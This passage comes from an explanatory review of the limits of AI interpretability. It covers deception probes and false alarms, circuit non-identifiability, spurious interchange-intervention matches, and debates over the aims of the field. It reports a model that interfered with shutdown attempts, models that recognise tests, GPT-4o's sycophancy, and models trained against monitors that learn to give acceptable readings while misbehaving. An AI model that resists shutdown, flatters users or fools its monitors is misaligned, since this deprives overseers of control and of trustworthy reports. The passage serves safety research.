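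Investigators usually look inside a model because they already suspect that it recognises a test. They are therefore using the tools to check an existing hypothesis, which makes controls particularly important. A measurement of test recognition should rise when realistic prompts gain signs of being a test, but not when they merely become longer or stranger. If recognition also affects behaviour, suppressing the signal should change how the model acts more than equally large random changes do. Even if both checks succeed, there is still some doubt about whether the results apply to prompts unlike those tested.

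### When most alarms are false

A developer might also run a probe on every answer a model gives, as an alarm for deception. Suppose the probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct:

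$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.01\times0.999}\approx 8.7\%$$

A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct if its errors are independent of the first's. If it has the same error rates and the developer acts only on answers that both checks flag, about 90 deceptive answers and 10 honest ones remain, so 90 per cent of the alarms are correct. But the combined system misses about 10 deceptive answers in every 100, instead of 5.

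Running the same probe again on the same activations gives the same score, so the share of alarms that are correct stays at 8.7 per cent. Training a new probe on the same examples may not help much either. Suppose both probes tend to flag fiction as deception, and the second flags half of the honest answers that the first flagged. That leaves about 500 false alarms and 90 correct ones, so only 15 per cent of the alarms are correct. A different kind of check, such as comparing the answer with records of what the model actually did, is more likely to have different errors.

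The false-alarm rate also needs a precise estimate. If a probe wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 honest test answers, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The share of alarms that are correct would be 16 per cent at the lower rate and 5 per cent at the higher one. As in the search for circuit edges, an AUROC close to 1 doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct when true cases are rare.

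### Whether usefulness should be the standard

These results have intensified a disagreement about how to judge interpretability research. Smith and colleagues argue that if autoencoders will ever help with ambitious goals, they should already do something that simpler methods can't. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare a dictionary with, so researchers can instead measure how much it helps with practical tasks, where they can't easily fool themselves.

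Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind report, gave Wiblin an example of this attitude in practice. His team investigated a model that interfered with attempts to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. They began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems first, and that clearer instructions would therefore stop the interference. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. They then ended the project without using any internal measurements.

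Other researchers think understanding has value before anyone has a use for it. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind report argued that people should study what interests them because nobody can predict which results will follow. Olah and Jermyn's defence of qualitative research, described earlier, supports a similar view, since researchers who don't yet know what to measure could easily choose the wrong tasks.

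Practical tests also favour simple methods because a fair test needs a known answer, and somebody usually had to obtain that answer without interpretability. The tests therefore leave out the situations where interpretability might matter most. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their own test has this limitation, but they still consider failure on it a bad sign for harder cases.

Marks takes a position between the two. He wants interpretability to be useful and thinks even vague, approximate understanding should already help, but he believes researchers have often chosen the wrong tasks. He sees most of its value in cases where people know what they want to change but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, he and his colleagues worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They reduced this reliance by removing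 dictionary features that seemed related to gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often, because researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

Simply deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than he had thought, and he is less confident that the method would work on a harder one. He maintains that the general argument for the method stands.

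Researchers can misunderstand why a useful tool works. The detector for fine-tuned models described earlier worked just as well with random directions as with autoencoder features. Without the random-direction control, the researchers might have used the features' labels to explain what the model had learned.

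## What careful measurement cannot settle

Suppose two different circuits each reproduce a network's answer on 1,000 prompts without a mistake. When a test finds no mistakes in $n$ cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true error rate is about $3/n$, so each circuit is probably wrong on at most 0.3 per cent of similar prompts. A million prompts without a mistake would lower this limit to 0.0003 per cent. The researcher would know the error rates far more precisely but would still have no reason to prefer one circuit to the other.

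*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces such ties to two causes. The first is underspecification, where many models fit the same data, as when several probes with very different weights may classify the same film reviews equally well. Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting the kinds of probe they allow. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, like the two pathways in the toy network described earlier. Reducing overdetermination requires new interventions.

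### Identifiability

If somebody always weighs two parcels together and the scale shows 10 kilograms, a more precise scale won't reveal what either parcel weighs. Weighing one of them alone will. Statisticians say that the separate weights are not identifiable from the total. A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its unknown parameters $\theta$ always imply different distributions of the data:

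$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

The position paper carries this idea over to explanations, using the three choices introduced earlier: the questions and their weights $\mu$, the admissible explanations $\mathcal{E}$, and the scoring rule $D$ behind the expected error $L_\mu$. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest expected error:

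$$\arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e) = \{e^*\}$$

Researchers can agree to ignore some differences, such as the length of the vector that represents a direction. Whether a task is identifiable depends on the network, the questions asked, and the explanations allowed. The effect of patching one attention head, averaged over a specified set of prompts, is identifiable because it is a single well-defined number. Whether the mechanism is located in that head may not be identifiable, because another pathway could also be enough to produce the behavior.

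Adding questions can only narrow the set of explanations that fit exactly. Let $Z(Q)$ be the set of explanations that answer every question in $Q$ correctly. If $Q'$ contains all the questions in $Q$ and some new ones, then

$$Z(Q') \subseteq Z(Q)$$

because an explanation must still answer all the old questions. Suppose 12 circuits reproduce a network's normal output, and 7 of them wrongly predict what happens when a researcher switches on a certain neuron. Five remain, and no later question can bring back the other seven. It also follows that nobody can make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions.

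This guarantee covers only exact fits, and explanations of large networks are rarely exact. With approximate fits, a new question can create a tie between two explanations. If explanation P has an error of 0.10 on the old question and Q has an error of 0.20, P fits better. If P's error on an equally weighted new question is 0.30 and Q's is 0.20, both average 0.20 across the two questions.

Allowing fewer explanations also reduces ties, but the restriction is an assumption. For example, a researcher who considers only one algorithm will never find a tie.

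Preferring simpler explanations is a restriction of this kind, but it doesn't always leave only one explanation. For example, it gives no reason to prefer either of the toy network's two interchangeable pathways. How simple an explanation is also depends on which operations count as basic. XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, takes one step if XOR itself counts as basic, and several if only AND, OR and NOT do.

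### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common such ties are by training networks small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first searched for circuits by removing everything outside each candidate and checking whether the circuit alone still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then interpreted these circuits by listing the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. For example, a neuron that is active whenever at least one input is 1 could be an OR gate. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 across all 85.

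They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. They counted a match only if every interchange intervention gave the result the algorithm predicted. Not counting narrower versions of the same match, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Two algorithms can both compute XOR but have different intermediate results. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 if the first statement is true and the second is false. Another computes "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and outputs 1 if either is true. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate results are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second.

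The figure of 45,543 probably exaggerates how many substantially different explanations there are, because ambiguities multiply. If three neurons each had eight possible interpretations that combined freely, one circuit would have 512 interpretations. On the other hand, the search left out interpretations that spread a single gate over several neurons. The 159 matches are more troubling, because interchange interventions are among the strictest tests in use, and they didn't narrow the candidates to one algorithm or one location.

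Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches grew from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

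Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A network that performs more tasks may have less room for spare pathways. This gives some reason to hope that large language models, which perform many tasks, are less ambiguous than the XOR networks.

The tests were also unusually easy to pass. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a circuit had to get only four cases right. A circuit in a language model has to work on thousands of varied prompts. But a language model also has far more components that could form a circuit, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

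Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the full network has either none or at least 3,209. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but say that anyone who believes it does must show why.

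### Matching any algorithm to any network

An interchange intervention needs a mapping that specifies which part of an activation to swap. The mapping $\phi$ converts the activations from two inputs into new coordinates. The researcher replaces one or more coordinates of the first with those of the second, and then converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}\,[\,\phi(h_{\text{first}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{second}})\,]\big)$$

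Researchers usually allow only rotations, which means that each new coordinate is a direction in the original activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. They proved that it is then possible to match any algorithm for a task to any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
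- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the proof works because a flexible enough mapping can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the mapping can in effect identify both inputs, determine the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network output that answer. The network then only outputs the result of a computation carried out by the mapping. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

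The theorem's fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, but experiments showed that the same result can occur in them. The experiments used the indirect-object task and an algorithm that checks whether the names come in the order Mary, John, John or Mary, John, Mary. With a small reversible neural network as the mapping, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex mapping had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

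In a small network that compared pairs of items, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the earlier layers held the relevant variables. Flexible mappings also removed this evidence, because they worked almost equally well in all three layers. One algorithm never got far above 50 per cent with any mapping, probably because the mappings were too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but training may not find it.

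Testing a mapping on sufficiently different inputs is one way to check whether it reflects how the model itself works. The mappings for the indirect-object task worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A mapping that matched the model's own way of tracking names should have worked on new names too.

The most common defence is to allow only linear mappings, which are too limited to act as general lookup tables. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would hope. But this accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task itself. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Sutter and colleagues call this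 a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They recommend linear mappings only when researchers have reason to think the features they want are stored linearly.

### Spurious matches with linear mappings

Later work found that linear mappings can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear mapping can join this neuron to the direction that controls the verb. Swapping in a female subject then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb's number.

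Real models already contain usable pairs of directions, so no one has to add a neuron. The method needs only two directions, one that separates two groups of inputs and one that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear mapping can join any such pair if the inputs form tight enough groups, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1b, a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation made gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

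That mechanism is implausible, but the same kind of mapping also seemed to find a much more plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B, the carried 1 of two-digit addition. Swapping the supposed carry changed the tens digit as predicted. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the mapping used, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.12 per cent after removing two random dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the effect, but the model apparently adds almost as well without these dimensions.

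The problem resembles the dormant-pathway illusion described earlier, except that the direction that changes the output can be one the model normally uses. The altered activations may therefore stay within their usual range, so checking that range won't always reveal the problem. A better check is to vary the activations along the two dimensions and see how the output changes. For genuine number agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. In the two spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

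### When a search finds nothing

A negative result is only as informative as the method is sensitive. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a model keeps track of the user's age. The method would detect such a signal 40 per cent of the time if it exists, and would report one 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the signal exists is still

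$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 39\%$$

If a method detected 95 per cent of such signals, the same result would lower the probability to 5 per cent. Researchers can roughly estimate a method's sensitivity by testing it on mechanisms they have planted, but nobody knows how sensitive it is to the mechanisms that large models learn by themselves.

A method can also miss information that is present in a form it can't detect. Suppose one activation holds the first input of XOR and another holds the second. A linear probe trained to read XOR from them can get at most three of the four combinations right, even though a later layer could easily compute the answer. A more flexible probe would get all four right, but it might be computing XOR itself. Using a more flexible probe therefore makes a negative result more informative but a positive result less informative.

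Part of the problem with sparse autoencoders is that the dictionary fails to reconstruct some of each activation. In 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that the passages larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller autoencoders did, so enlarging the dictionary was not a reliable way to find what smaller ones had missed. The gap had still not closed in the 2026 experiments by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, where a fully trained autoencoder left 15 per cent of the variance unexplained in one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

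*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggests one reason extra dictionary entries might not help. Some concepts occupy a curve or surface rather than a single direction, like the days of the week around a circle in the earlier example. An autoencoder can keep improving its reconstruction by covering such a shape with more and more entries while adding few new concepts. It is uncertain how often this happens in real language models.

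The remaining 15 per cent may still be important, because variance is a poor guide to importance. In the J-lens experiments described earlier, the part of each concept's direction that had most of the effect contained only 6 to 15 per cent of the variance. An auditor who finds no sign of deception among an autoencoder's features therefore cannot rule out that the model represents deception in the remainder.

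The search also covers only what somebody thought to look for. If a probe's training examples of deception are all false statements, it may miss a model that misleads people by leaving things out. Autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, but whoever labels an entry still has to recognise what the examples that activate it have in common. Training a model against a measurement can also make the measurement uninformative, because the model may learn to produce acceptable readings while the behaviour they used to track continues.

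Negative results are more useful when researchers report what their search could have detected. Readers learn very little from "We found no deception feature." The claim "None of these 500 directions changes the rate of false answers by more than 2 percentage points on these prompts" is narrower, but other researchers can check it and see which possibilities remain untested.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

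Even when a question has a single answer, finding it may take too much computation. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the number of possible circuits has 9,781 digits. That number alone doesn't make the problem hard, because there may be a way to find the right circuit without checking them all, just as a computer can sort a long list without trying every order.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for simple feedforward networks, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour. If the complexity classes P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of these problems in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Finding several kinds of approximate solution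 is also intractable, and limiting certain features of the network or circuit often doesn't make the problem tractable.

These results concern the worst case. They imply that any fast method must either fail on some networks or give up the guarantee that its circuit is the smallest, but not that trained language models are among the hard cases. Scheduling problems are intractable in the same sense, yet companies routinely solve large ones because real schedules have structure that the worst cases lack. Trained networks may also have helpful structure, though nobody has shown that they have enough.

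Easier questions can still be useful. Adolfi and colleagues show that a researcher can quickly find a circuit with at least one component it can't do without. The researcher removes components in a fixed order. The full network reproduces the behaviour and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single component must stop the circuit from reproducing it. With 1,000 components, the researcher can find such a point in about 10 checks by repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary components, but the researcher knows one that it needs. Despite the hardness results, other work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

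Computational difficulty and non-identifiability are separate problems, and a faster computer would help only with the first. The XOR networks were small enough for a computer to examine every circuit, and the search still found thousands that fit equally well.

### Realists, pragmatists and sceptics

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter, largely because they want different things from an explanation.

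Realists hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, which researchers can try to discover. They can point out that a network is a definite program and that the theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a program to implement an algorithm. On this view, the tests used on the XOR networks were too lenient, since thousands of circuits passed them. The position paper accepts that realism could be right, but argues that realists need identifiability most, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm while a different one fits the evidence equally well.

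Pragmatists accept any explanation that is adequate to a purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour, even if several are. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the underlying quantities differently but make the same predictions. Pragmatists still have to state the purpose. In the two-pathway network, "the circuit is A" is adequate for predicting normal outputs but not for switching off the behaviour. The position paper favours pragmatism, provided the purpose is stated. Researchers may choose their questions freely, but which explanation best answers a chosen question is a matter of fact.

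A third group looks for qualities that make one explanation better than another when both fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw such "explanatory virtues" from several traditions in the philosophy of science. These virtues include simplicity and unification, which means accounting for many observations with the same few principles. Unification could help researchers choose between explanations that fit a single task equally well. If one account of a circuit also predicts how the same heads behave on ten other tasks, that is a good reason to prefer it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recognise that the field needs a clearer definition of simplicity.

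The position paper partly adopts this approach, using virtues to limit which explanations are admissible or to give some of them a higher prior probability. Its main objection is that the other virtues, like simplicity, don't always single out one explanation. Training also isn't guaranteed to produce the mechanism that people would find most elegant.

Some sceptics think the whole aim is mistaken. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are too complex to reduce to mechanisms that a person could understand. They compare models with complex systems such as the weather and the brain, and argue that years of work on mechanisms have produced little. They would rather work from the top down, by studying and controlling representations spread across many neurons.

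The exhaustive searches don't directly support this view, because they found too many simple explanations, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott expect none that are both simple and accurate. Their alternative also has measurement problems, since a claim that a distributed representation stands for honesty needs the same kinds of evidence as the earlier claims about a sentiment direction.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to several sceptical arguments, including the claim that understanding neural networks is impossible. He argues that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a reasonable argument for trying, but in the microprocessor study, complete access was not enough to produce understanding. Potts allows that current approaches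 may fail and that researchers may have to find others.

Another complaint is that interpretability hasn't improved AI systems. Potts gives counterexamples going back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus designed a better image classifier by using a method for explaining an existing one's decisions. More recently, the discovery of induction heads in language models led to better designs for a different type of network. He also counts informal analysis of model behaviour as interpretability, which makes it easier to show the field has been useful. Sceptics could accept many of his examples and still doubt that anyone will reconstruct a large model's algorithms.

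Potts finds the criticism about safety the hardest to answer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations helped. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely in the near term mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as situations become more adversarial.
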